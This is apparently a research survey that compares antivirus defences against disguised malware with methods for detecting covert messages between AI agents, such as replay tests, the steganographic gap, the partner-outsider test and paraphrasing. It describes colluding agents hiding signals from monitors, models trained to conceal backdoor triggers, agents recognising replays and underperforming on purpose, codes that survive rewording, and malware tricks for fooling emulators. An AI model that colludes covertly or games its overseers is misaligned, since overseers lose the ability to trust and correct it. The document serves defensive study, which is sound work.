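An emulator never reproduces a real computer exactly, and Nachenberg saw in 1997 that even an unintended difference could help a virus. For example, if a virus's decryption routine used instructions that worked only on the older 80286 processor, a scanner that emulated the newer 80486 would fail to decrypt the virus's body. Emulating every file on all the main processor types would take about 20 runs per file, far too many for a usable product.

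The operating system is harder still to imitate. Ször and Ferrie thought DOS could be emulated almost perfectly because it was simple and ran one task at a time. Windows runs many tasks at once and relies on many system functions and third-party components. Virus Bulletin describes malware variants that exploited this complexity. First seen at the end of 2006, they called obscure Windows functions with invalid inputs and checked whether the correct error came back. An emulator could pass only if it reproduced the errors as well as the normal results.

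Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues, in *A fistful of red-pills* (2009), showed how easily one can find such differences, even in the processor alone. A red pill is a test a program can use to tell whether it is running in an emulator. The researchers put a real processor and an emulated one into the same state, with the same contents in registers and memory, and had both execute one instruction. If the results differed, that instruction and starting state became a candidate red pill. They repeated each candidate on several real processors and several versions of the emulator, and kept only those that gave the right answer every time.

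Their program tried 50,000 starting states on QEMU and Bochs, two emulators that malware analysts often used. In about two hours, without human help, it found 20,728 reliable red pills for QEMU and 2,973 for Bochs, though many of these exposed the same underlying fault. The QEMU red pills involved 875 different instruction codes, and the Bochs red pills involved 171. Of the 875 QEMU codes, 660 showed a difference in the part of the processor that handles numbers with decimal fractions.

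The researchers then wrote a few harmless programs that did one thing on a real processor and another in an emulator. They submitted the programs to Anubis and Renovo, two public analysis services built on QEMU. Every report described the behaviour meant for an emulator. The experiment showed that two working services could be misled without their operators noticing, but it involved no real malware, so it does not indicate how many attackers used this technique.

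### Making the emulator harder to recognise

Developers can respond by correcting the differences between an emulator and a real processor. Paleari and colleagues generated red pills with a method taken from a tool for testing emulators, so each red pill also identifies an error that a developer can fix. However, fixing the errors takes longer than finding them, and the method missed some clues. It compared registers, memory and error signals, but not how long an instruction takes, which can also reveal an emulator.

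Another reply is to run the suspicious program on the real processor. Hardware virtualization lets a modern processor run a whole operating system in a separate compartment while other software supervises it. Paleari and colleagues describe Ether, a malware analysis system built this way. Because the program's instructions run directly on the processor, they give the same results as on an ordinary computer, so the program can't detect the analysis by testing for wrong results. But the analyst sees less. An emulator carries out every instruction itself, so its makers can easily add a check to any of them. With virtualization, the supervising software has to interrupt the program to observe it in that detail, which can slow the program considerably.

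Neither reply helps with a virus that reads the date, decrypts itself if it is Monday, and otherwise stops. In 2007, Moser and colleagues tackled this by exploring several execution paths, the different sequences of instructions that a program follows depending on its inputs. Their system tracks which values come from outside the program, such as the date. When the program reaches a choice that depends on one of these values, the system saves a copy of the program's entire state. It follows one path, then returns to the saved copy, changes the date to Monday everywhere the program has stored it, and follows the other. The analyst does not have to guess in advance which day matters.

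A program that makes 20 independent yes-or-no checks has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible paths, and its writer can add meaningless checks to create more. The method is therefore better suited to an antivirus laboratory than to a customer's computer. It also requires working out what input each path needs. If the virus computes its key from the intended victim's name, forcing it to continue with the wrong name decrypts the body into nonsense.

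Some analysts are now trying to avoid running the malware at all. Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, built a prototype that gives a language model data about a packed file from the code-analysis tool radare2. The prototype prompts the model to find the code that decrypts the hidden parts and to write a short Python function that does the same job. This revives the approach that Nachenberg found too laborious in the 1990s, with a model in place of the analyst. Running a function that a model wrote after reading malware is risky, and Gen Digital considered doing that step in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Delays and red pills would not affect a correct function, since the malware never runs, but the function still needs the key.

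## Replaying messages to the agent that received them

Replay, which means giving a logged message to the receiver again, is the closest counterpart to emulation. A virus carries its own decoder, but the decoder for a hidden message is in the receiver, so an overseer has to run the receiver.

Replay is easy to set up for agents that run on language models. Such an agent chooses each action by reading a prompt, which contains its instructions, its notes and the messages from other agents. If the company keeps the prompt, it can give it to a fresh instance of the model and see what the instance does. It can also change one message and leave the rest of the prompt the same. For the two code reviewers, the company could change "the build looked fine this morning" to "the build looked fine today" and replay the second agent's prompt, while keeping any approval from reaching the real code. If the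 agent now reads the code before deciding, the words "this morning" affected what it did.

The result of a replay is harder to interpret than a match with a known signature, because it is an ordinary action, such as approving a change, and the receiver may have an innocent reason for it. For example, "Looked fine" is reassuring in plain English, so any agent might be less careful after reading it. Researchers therefore give the same message to an outsider, an agent that doesn't know the private convention and so can react to the plain meaning but not to a hidden one.

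### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues quantified this comparison using usable information, which is how much a message helps a particular reader with a particular task. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. To measure usable information, the overseer picks a question with a known answer and records how often an agent answers correctly, first without the message and then with it. The improvement is the message's usable information for that agent.

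Suppose the question is whether the sender wants the next change approved or rejected, and both are equally likely.

| | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with the message | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Outsider | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two:

gap = receiver's usable information − outsider's usable information = 35 − 5 = 30 percentage points

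Dividing by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 30 / 35 ≈ 0.86

So the outsider missed about 86 per cent of what the receiver gained from the message. A value of 1 means that the outsider gained nothing, 0 means that it gained as much as the receiver, and a negative value means that it gained more.

In the formal definition, each accuracy is the best that an agent of that kind could achieve. In practice, the researchers prompt the agent and measure its accuracy, so an agent that performs below its ability distorts the result. If a message makes an agent less accurate, they count the message's usable information as zero, because the agent could have ignored it.

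The gap reflects how useful a hidden message is, whatever its length. A message of "approve" or "reject" takes a single bit but can produce a large gap. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, explains why usefulness is a better measure than length. Agents that can pass only a few secret bits may spend them on the fact that does the most damage, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, so limiting the amount of hidden communication does not limit the harm. A hidden watermark that only identifies the company behind a text produces no gap, because it does not help anyone with the task.

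### Testing the gap on known codes

In the main experiments by Anwar and colleagues, a model writes notes while it works on a problem and then answers from the notes, so sender and receiver are the same model. The researchers knew where the codes were because they had added them or trained the model to use them.

The researchers began with a cipher that they applied themselves. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The receiver got these solutions in plain English, while the outsider, another copy of the model, got them with some words in a simple cipher. Without a solution, either copy answered about 32 per cent of the problems correctly. With a solution in plain English, the receiver answered 91 per cent correctly.

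| Chance that each word is in cipher | Outsider's accuracy with the solution | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | −0.02 |
| 25% | 86% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 48% | 0.74 |
| 100% | 28% | 1.00 |

The gap grows with the amount of cipher, as it should. However, the receiver never had to decode anything, so this experiment doesn't show that the measure would detect a code that agents were actually using.

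The cipher left digits unchanged, so the model first had to spell out every number. When the researchers skipped this step, the gap stayed at 0.15 or less even with every word in cipher, because the outsider could work out the answer from the digits. Text like this could still hide other information. In a test with multiple-choice questions, the researchers planted a remark about being evaluated in about half of the solutions. With every word in cipher, the outsider answered the questions almost as well as the receiver (68 against 70 per cent), so an overseer who compared only their answers would have found almost no gap. But the outsider could only guess whether the remark was there (49 against 87 per cent).

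A poorly matched outsider can also give misleading results. Plain solutions raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 15 to 93 per cent. It gained more than the receiver because it was much worse without help, so the gap between the receiver's gain and its own was −19 points. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still slightly negative for this model but already positive for the better-matched outsider.

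In the second experiment, the receiver did have to decode. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on a puzzle in which the model tracks a coin through a series of flips. The first version wrote its notes in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Code words the receiver knows | Code words the outsider knows | Normalised gap |
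|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Same as the outsider | Same as the receiver | About 0 |

In the second and third rows the outsider lacks two words, but the gaps are very different. An outsider that knows two of the four words can presumably guess the others from context. The gap also shrank when the researchers made an outsider reason for longer before answering, and the outsider worked out the meaning of "Sun" and "Moon" more often.

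The third experiment used the GPT-4.1 model that the researchers had trained to reason in cipher. The model solved programming problems while inserting a backdoor, a hidden fault triggered by one secret input. The test was to identify that input from the model's notes. After training on 5,000 examples, the model recovered the input from its own notes 87 per cent of the time. An ordinary GPT-4.1 succeeded 80 per cent of the time and GPT-5 30 per cent, giving normalised gaps of 0.10 and 0.65 respectively. How well the notes hide the input therefore seems to depend on which outside model reads them.

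With 6,000 examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 reached the maximum of 1.00, but this is weak evidence of a better code. The model that wrote the notes now recovered the input only 24 per cent of the time. GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply, and the gap is the same whether an outside model refuses to read a message or is unable to.

A control experiment used a code that any reader could understand. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without mentioning nationality. In the invented data, nationality decided who got a loan. The trained model and an untrained copy both predicted the decision from the summary with 88 per cent accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The tone carried information, but that information was not hidden from the untrained copy.

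In a related test, the researchers taught a model six private codes for nationality, two in the formatting of the summary, two in its wording and two in its meaning. The receiver always predicted the decision correctly. An outsider trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48 and 74 per cent of the time, which left gaps of 27 to 52 points. The comparison therefore detected all six codes, including those in the meaning. However, unfamiliar writing can also look like a private code, and this inflated the largest gap. The outsider was not used to the style of those summaries and approved almost everyone. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35.

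### Comparing how two agents act

A positive gap shows that the receiver can decode a message when asked, but not that it would use the message in its own work. Denamganaï also points out that the experiments on the gap did not test communication between separate agents. The partner-outsider test, from October 2026, addresses both limitations for one kind of code. The overseer rewords a message without changing its meaning, replays both versions to the receiver (the "partner") and to an outsider, and compares how much each agent's actions change. The overseer doesn't need to ask a special question, because the agents carry on with their task.

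The test used the simulated market in which the first letter of one seller's message told another seller what to do with its price. Three sellers and three buyers, all running on the model DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten simulated hours. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. Once an hour, a seller could send a message, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. The first colluding seller's messages came from a script of eight bland remarks about the market. Each remark had two versions with the same meaning, one beginning with S and the other with L. In the markets with a code, the partner's private instructions gave the meaning of each letter.

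For each sampled hour, Denamganaï took the prompt that the partner had received and had another model reword the first seller's message. This changed the first letter in 236 of 240 cases. The partner then replied five times to the original prompt and five times to the reworded one. The outsider was a fresh instance of the same model, given the partner's role and public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

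Each reply counted as lowering the price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing the offer. To compare two sets of replies, Denamganaï used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares of each action:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

Here *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of action *a* in the two sets. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no action in common. Suppose the partner replies as follows.

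| Message | Lower | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 |
| Original, second batch | 0 | 5 |
| Reworded | 4 | 1 |

The distance between the original and the reworded message is ½ (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6. But a model's replies vary by chance, and the two batches of replies to the original differ by ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Subtracting this noise leaves 0.4 for the partner. If the outsider raises its price every time, the same calculation gives 0 for the outsider, and the score for this hour is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

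Denamganaï ran ten markets of each of five kinds. Each row of the table below gives the score averaged over 40 sampled hours, with a 95 per cent interval that accounts for sampling error. The last two rows come from the same ten markets, in which the first seller both used the code and stated an intention in plain words. The code and the stated intention agreed in some hours and conflicted in others.

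| Market | Score | 95% interval | Markets flagged by a monitor that read all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention that agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
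| Code, stated intention that conflicts | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

The score clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one. In the first run, the whole difference came from the partner, whose replies shifted by 0.615, while the outsider's did not shift. The score separated the markets even though the partner obeyed the code inconsistently, following the letter in only 25 of the 44 hours when it conflicted with the stated intention.

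The monitor, a language model called Claude Haiku 5.5, gave no useful verdicts. It flagged the markets with only a code less often than the markets with no collusion, and it never named the colluding pair. No monitor could have distinguished the markets with just a shared bonus from those with a bonus and a code by reading only the first seller's messages, because the script was the same in both and only the partner's behaviour differed.

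A figure of 0 proves little by itself, because an outsider that ignored every message would also have a figure of 0. Denamganaï therefore replaced some messages with others that had a different meaning. Where the first seller stated its intentions in plain words, this shifted the outsider's replies by about 0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104, so the outsider did react slightly. The reaction may have been small because the outsider understood the messages but distrusted a competitor.

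This is a promising result from an easy case. It comes from one model in one market. The code was scripted, so the result does not show whether agents would invent such a code or keep it secret. An overseer with the partner's full prompt could have found the code by reading the prompt, because the private instructions spelled it out and the partner's notes mentioned it in all 40 sampled hours of the markets with only a code. Replay would be more useful when the private notes are themselves in code, or when the receiver learned the convention in training that the outsider did not share.

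The test detects private conventions, including harmless ones such as an abbreviation for a long product name. Unpackers have the same limitation, since they also find hidden code in legitimate software.

### What the overseer needs

Both tests require that the overseer can replay the message, observe the response safely and see the effect in time. Anwar and colleagues set these three conditions.

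The first condition often fails when the agents belong to different companies. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that a monitor on a shared marketplace cannot see the private prompts or internal workings of agents that other organisations run. It sees only messages and actions, and often not all of those. The company that runs the receiver could replay the messages, but it may be profiting from the collusion. Antivirus companies rarely have this problem, except with malware that takes its key from the target machine.

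Even an overseer with full access may omit something that matters from a test. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message can be useless to the receiver in a test and valuable in real use, if decoding it requires a fact missing from the test. The gap is then exactly zero, however carefully the overseer measures it. The missing fact could be the state of a website, or whether the receiver believes someone is testing it. The closest parallel is again malware that needs a particular machine.

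The overseer also has to ask the right question. The researchers prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message produces no gap on any question in the list but produces one on a question outside it. Adding questions never makes evasion easier, so they recommend a set of questions based on specific threats. Analysts faced a similar choice with metamorphic viruses when they decided where to stop the emulator.

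The partner-outsider test avoids this choice of question, but it misses codes carried by a message's topic, because a faithful rewording keeps the topic. It also changes only the latest message, so it can miss an instruction that arrived earlier. Antivirus emulation has no close equivalent of these weaknesses, because the scanner runs the program unaltered.

Both replay tests also need an outsider, which a scanner does not, and choosing one is difficult. If the outsider is a copy of the receiver's model, the test can miss a convention that comes from shared training. A weaker or less cooperative model can create a gap between receiver and outsider even when the messages contain no code. Denamganaï proposes comparing several outsiders, including one from another provider. A score that rises only with the other provider's model would suggest that the convention comes from the training. Nobody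 has yet tried this with the partner-outsider test.

Safety is the easiest condition to meet when the response is only text or a price. An agent that uses tools needs a simulated environment that returns believable results when the agent opens a file or a website. Emulator designers had the same problem with viruses that looked up a particular website.

The last condition, that the effect appears quickly, fails if the receiver stores an instruction and acts on it weeks later, like a virus that waits for a certain day. An overseer can replay the agent's input with a different date, much as Moser and colleagues did with programs, but has to guess which facts might trigger the agent. Schroeder de Witt adds that detecting a hidden message by its effects helps only if those effects appear in time to prevent the harm.

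Replay is also slow. Denamganaï's procedure took 46 replies for each message: 15 from each agent as described above, and another eight from each to check whether it was responding to the meaning. Applying it to the roughly 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board of July 2026 would take about 3.2 million replies, even if each item had only one suspected reader. It was likewise impractical for antivirus companies to emulate every program for five minutes. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening messages with statistical methods that need little computation and measuring the gap only in suspicious cases.

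### Receivers that recognise a replay

An agent could look for signs of a replay, much as some malware looks for signs of an emulator. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activity that support this. Signs of recognising a test appeared in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model.

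A replay should be harder to recognise than a test written from scratch, because almost all of the prompt comes from real work. The edited message and the simulated tools could still reveal that it is a test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related clue by asking eight models whether someone had inserted text into their own earlier replies. In a replay, the overseer usually edits another agent's message, so the receiver can't compare the edited version with a memory of writing the original.

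If a receiver suspects it is being tested, it could perform badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that their measure makes this difficult, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to do about as well as the outsider, and the overseer can keep the outsider's identity secret or use several outsiders. The partner-outsider test offers less protection, because a colluding seller could pass it by ignoring the first letter and setting its price as an honest seller would.

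Unlike a scanner checking a new file, the overseer has a record of what the agent did when the message first arrived. If the agent cut its price then but never does so when the same prompt is replayed, the mismatch is suspicious. Denamganaï checked for such mismatches to make sure the replays were realistic. With the prompt unchanged, the partner's most common reply matched the recorded action in 207 of 233 hours. These agents had no reason to behave differently in a replay, so a mismatch in roughly one hour in nine is normal chance variation, and an overseer would need many messages to notice a receiver that was pretending.

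Agents could also demand proof that a message is genuine. Schroeder de Witt warns that an overseer could then no longer pose as a colluding agent to check for a secret channel, and Denamganaï accepts that authentication could defeat the partner-outsider test. A receiver that rejected only altered messages might still expose itself by obeying the originals. The replay test fails if the receiver can tell that even an unaltered message is a replay, because it can then respond innocently to both versions. Forbidding authentication could prevent this, but honest agents need it to protect themselves from impostors.

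## Normalizing code and paraphrasing messages

With emulation and replay, a defender leaves the disguise in place and observes what happens when the program or the receiving agent runs. A defender can also try to remove the disguise. Antivirus researchers wrote programs called normalizers to do this, so that ordinary signatures match again. For AI agents, the counterpart is a trusted model that rewords every message so that the choice of words no longer carries hidden information.

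### Undoing three disguises

*Malware Normalization* (Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues, 2005) describes a normalizer that undoes three common disguises: reordered code, junk instructions and packing. The normalizer outputs another program file, which any existing antivirus product can scan.

The normalizer deals with reordering first. A virus can store its instructions in a scrambled order and connect them with jumps, which are instructions that send the processor to another place in the program. Suppose operation 9 on the toy computer is a jump, so that `906` continues at the sixth instruction. The toy program could then look like this:

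`906 212 908 124 902 113 904 310`

The computer jumps to the sixth instruction (`113`), then to the fourth (`124`), the second (`212`) and the eighth (`310`), so it still prints 7, but the signature `124 212` no longer appears.

To find needless jumps, the normalizer looks for instructions that the program can reach only by jumping. One of the jumps to each such instruction is unnecessary. In the example, each of the four working instructions comes right after a jump in the file, so the program can reach it only by another jump. The normalizer replaces the jump to each instruction with the instruction itself, which gives `113 124 212 310`.

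The normalizer removes junk next. Some junk is obvious, such as operation 0, but several instructions can also each do something and together cancel out. In one of the researchers' examples, four instructions store a number, add 1 to the stored copy, load it back and subtract 1. The normalizer takes stretches of code with a single entry and a single exit, uses automatic theorem provers to check whether they leave every value unchanged, and deletes those that do.

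To unpack the program, the normalizer runs it in the emulator QEMU and watches for newly written code, much as Renovo does. It then builds a new file that starts at the decrypted code, and repeats the process if there are several layers of packing.

Christodorescu and colleagues disguised known viruses and scanned them with four antivirus products, before and after normalization. The first two rows of the table are for the virus Beagle.Y with 90 per cent of the program disguised. The last row is for 90 packed versions of the Netsky and Beagle viruses.

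| Disguise | Norton | McAfee | Sophos | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Junk | 100% → 100% | 17% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Packing | 60% → 76% | 58% → 94% | 59% → 83% | 29% → 82% |

Norton and ClamAV detected Beagle.Y under the first two disguises without normalization, because their signatures matched the virus's data and the disguises changed only its code. Packing was harder for all four scanners. Some signatures depended on where the program started, and certain packers shifted that point. When the researchers corrected the starting point by hand, the scanners detected those viruses reliably. ClamAV also lacked signatures for the unpacked form of some viruses.

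The researchers got the perfect scores on disguises they had designed the normalizer to undo, although they modelled those disguises on tools that virus writers used. The prototype was also slow. Undoing reordering or packing took 10 to 15 seconds per program, so processing 10,000 programs on one computer would take about 28 hours even at the faster speed. Checking for junk took much longer, and a person had to help reassemble the code.

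### Running a virus's rules backwards

Metamorphic viruses also replace instructions with equivalent ones and change which registers they use. The metamorphic file from the first section does both on the toy computer. Four steps convert its six instructions to standard form.

| Step | Program |
|---|---|
| Metamorphic copy | `152 255 067 183 285 380` |
| Remove the useless instruction | `152 255 183 285 380` |
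| Replace "put in 2, then double it" with "put in 4" | `154 183 285 380` |
| Prepare the smaller number first | `183 154 285 380` |
| Number the boxes in order of use | `113 124 212 310` |

The last line contains the signature `124 212`. If the normalizer numbered the boxes before it sorted the numbers, it would instead end with `123 114 221 320`, which also prints 7 but does not match the signature.

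*Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2006) addressed this problem with the mathematics of repeatedly replacing one expression with another. A metamorphic virus carries the replacement rules it uses to rewrite itself, and an analyst can extract and reverse them.

Suppose that a toy virus has two rules. It may replace `154` with `152 255`, and it may add `067` after `255`. The reversed rules are:

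1. `152 255` → `154`
2. `255 067` → `255`

The metamorphic file begins with `152 255 067`. If the normalizer applies rule 2 first, it gets `152 255` and then `154`. If it applies rule 1 first, it gets `154 067` and stops there, because rule 2 needs a `255`. Two copies of one virus could therefore end up in different forms. With a third rule, `154 067` → `154`, both orders produce `154`.

Adding rules until no such conflict remains is called completion. The rewriting must also end, so Walenstein and colleagues orient each rule so that it makes the code shorter or, at equal length, moves it earlier in a fixed ordering. If no conflicts remain and the rewriting always ends, every copy of the virus has exactly one standard form, whatever the order of the steps.

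Completion can go on forever, because each new rule may conflict with others, and there is no general way to know in advance whether it will succeed. Many rules also hold only under certain conditions. For example, an instruction that changes a register is junk only if the program never uses the new value, which can be hard to determine.

Walenstein and colleagues tested the idea on Evol, the Windows virus that disguised even its constant data. They estimated that one copy could produce at least 10<sup>686</sup> different direct offspring. They worked out the virus's rules by reading its code, and got 55 reversed rules. Their first normalizer skipped completion and ignored the rules' conditions, but it used rules that had no conditions whenever it could. They ran it on 26 copies from six generations. The virus had grown from 2,182 lines to an average of 8,455, and normalization brought the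 last generation back to about 2,204. On average, at least 98 per cent of each normalized copy matched the normalized original.

After the researchers added more rules by hand, all 26 copies came out as the same 2,166 lines. The second normalizer still ignored the conditions and applied a rule wrongly in three places. The researchers accepted this because a harmless program is very unlikely to differ from Evol in only three lines.

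The method works only for viruses whose rewriting engine an analyst has studied. Walenstein and colleagues consider this tolerable because new engines are rare and virus writers often reuse old ones. General normalizers, such as the one by Christodorescu and colleagues, don't require studying the engine, but they cannot guarantee that all copies of a virus will be reduced to the same form. Sharma and Sahay mention a later general normalizer that stores many kinds of disguise and detected up to 81 per cent of metamorphic malware.

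### Why no normalizer is complete

A complete normalizer would give two programs the same standard form exactly when they do the same thing. Comparing the forms would then show whether any two programs are equivalent, which no general method can decide. Every normalizer therefore misses some disguises or gives the same form to programs that do different things.

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda examined how difficult a virus writer could make it to analyze a program by only reading its code. They hid fixed numbers, such as the destination of a jump, behind calculations that always give the same result. A tool that cannot work out where a jump leads cannot put the code back in order.

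One version of this disguise relies on a famous problem in logic called 3SAT. It concerns formulas such as

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*)

in which each bracket, or clause, has three terms. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. With *a* false and *b* true, this formula is true whatever the other letters are. For long formulas, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If a hidden number depends on a formula with no solution, a tool that reads the code has to prove that there is none before it can be certain of the number. A tool that could always determine such numbers exactly could therefore also solve 3SAT.

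Moser and colleagues disguised three e-mail worms in this way and with simpler calculations. Two of four commercial scanners missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. The scanners that did better used signatures for the worms' data, which a virus writer could encrypt. A research tool that searched code for suspicious combinations of system functions detected all three originals but none of the disguised versions. The simpler calculations more than tripled the size of ordinary Linux programs on average, but programs that used the processor heavily took only about 50 per cent longer to run.

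None of this stops an emulator, because the program computes the number when it runs. Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders should combine reading code with running it.

The link to 3SAT also protects less than it appears to. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, point out that 3SAT is known to be hard only in the worst case, and many randomly generated formulas are easy. They designed a version for which resolution, a standard proof method, needs exponentially long proofs, but then showed how to defeat that version without a proof.

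An antivirus scanner can tolerate an occasional mistake, so it can guess. In a random formula with 50 letters and 300 clauses, any given choice of true and false satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, and all 300 with probability (7/8)<sup>300</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. There are 2<sup>50</sup> choices, about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the expected number of solutions is about 0.005, and fewer than one in 200 such formulas has any solution. A scanner that recognises this kind of formula and assumes it has no solution will nearly always be right. Sheridan and Sherr suspect that similar guesses would work against other disguises of this type, because a virus writer who needs hard problems with known answers has to choose them from a recognisable subset.

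### Rewording messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that normalizes everything an agent sends out. It first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and standardises the spacing and the order of fields in structured data. A reader would not notice these changes, so they are like deleting junk instructions from malware. The system then replaces synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with one standard choice, much as Walenstein and colleagues reversed a list of replacement rules. Finally, a language model with a fixed prompt rephrases the whole message.

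Paraphrasing messages is easier than normalizing malware in one respect. A malware normalizer has to reduce all copies of a virus to the same form, because a scanner will compare the result with a stored signature. A paraphraser can word its output differently each time, as long as the output depends only on the original message's meaning and not on its wording.

Someone has to decide which details of a message are part of its meaning. The two code reviewers used "this morning" in place of "today" to signal approval. A paraphraser that turns "the build looked fine this morning" into "the latest build has no problems" removes the signal. A more careful paraphraser might keep the time of day as a fact the reader needs, and so pass the signal on.

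Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They were mainly concerned that a model might hide reasoning steps in its text, but the same test applies to messages between agents. In each trial, a program based on a language model answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer. A second model, GPT-3.5, paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. Another model judged the answers before and after paraphrasing to check whether their quality had dropped.

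The hiding programs used several types of code. Some adjusted the statistics of word choice, as watermarks do. Others relied on invented abbreviations, a stated age or the choice of opening sentence, and one let the model devise its own code. Roger and Greenblatt estimated how much information survived from how often the decoder recovered the whole string:

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *f*))

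Here *n* is the number of hidden bits and *f* is the share of strings that the decoder recovered perfectly. A stated age between 0 and 63 has 64 possible values, which is 6 bits. If the decoder recovered half the ages, *C* would be 6 − 0.5 − 3.5, or about 2 bits. If it only guessed at random, *f* would be 1/64 and *C* would be 0.

Under the right conditions, paraphrasing reduced even the best of these codes to an average of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). At that rate, sending a 128-bit secret key would take about 43 kilobytes. But 3 bits are enough to pick one of eight prearranged instructions, so paraphrasing is better at stopping agents from smuggling out long secrets than from sending each other short signals.

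The 3-bit figure is also three years old, and the strongest model in the experiments was GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt wrote the hiding programs themselves and thought them more capable than the models of the time. They treated 3 bits as an upper limit only on the assumption that models could not devise better codes than theirs. Today's models may well be able to devise better ones.

They also chose a paraphraser weaker than the model behind most of the codes. A paraphraser that could interpret a code might preserve it as part of the meaning. This is a reason not to use another copy of the agents' model as the paraphraser, since it may share their convention.

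### Codes that survive rewording

Paraphrasing preserves codes carried by a message's topic, for the same reason that the partner-outsider test misses them. It also preserves codes carried by the facts a message includes or the attitude it expresses. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) call paraphrasing an insufficient solution because it leaves what they term semantic entropy, the uncertainty about what a message will mean rather than how the sender will word it.

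Suppose a sender can choose between *k* statements with different meanings, all innocent in the circumstances. If an ordinary reader can still tell from the paraphrase which statement the sender made, so can the receiver, and the choice carries up to log₂ *k* bits. A choice between eight remarks about the market therefore carries up to 3 bits per message. If each remark is about 60 characters long, a kilobyte of them carries about 50 bits, far more than the 3 bits that got past Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser.

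A paraphraser that sometimes distorts meaning does not help much. If it scrambled one remark in ten, the formula above, with *n* = 3 and *f* = 0.9, would still give about 2.25 bits. The overseer would lose a tenth of the honest remarks and remove only a quarter of the hidden information.

Experiments have produced codes of this kind. Mathew and colleagues reported in 2024 that some hidden messages survived paraphrasing. Anwar and colleagues cite this work as a case in which models learned to hide messages through training against an overseer, whereas in most studies researchers taught or prompted the model to use a particular scheme.

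A malware normalizer preserves what a program does, so a scanner can still find the harmful behavior. Paraphrasing preserves what a message means, but agents can use a harmless meaning as a code for something else. "Shipping is slow this week" could be such a signal, and it would still look harmless after any number of faithful rewordings. To find the code, an overseer has to ask why the agent mentioned shipping at all. Motwani and colleagues suggest checking whether something the sender legitimately knows explains the message.

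### Destroying a code and detecting one

An overseer can use paraphrasing to destroy a code or to detect one, and success at one does not imply success at the other.

The overseer rewords every message to destroy any hidden code, and delivers only the reworded version. This may stop two agents from coordinating, but the overseer does not learn that they tried. Antivirus programs have no real equivalent, because a normalized virus is as harmful as the original. They normalize a copy only to examine it.

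To detect a code, the overseer compares the effects of the original and reworded messages, as in the partner-outsider test. The overseer needs to reword only a sample of messages, and the agents can keep exchanging the originals.

| | Destroying a code | Detecting a code |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to reword | All of them | A sample |
| What the receiver gets | Only the new wording | In the test, both versions |
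| What the overseer learns | Nothing about who used a code | Whether the wording mattered |
| Effect on honest work | Errors in rewording reach every agent | None outside the test |

According to Roger and Greenblatt, Lanham and colleagues showed in 2023 that the language models of the time were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their written reasoning on mathematics and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt inferred that those models were probably not hiding steps in the wording, because rewording would have lowered their scores if they had been.

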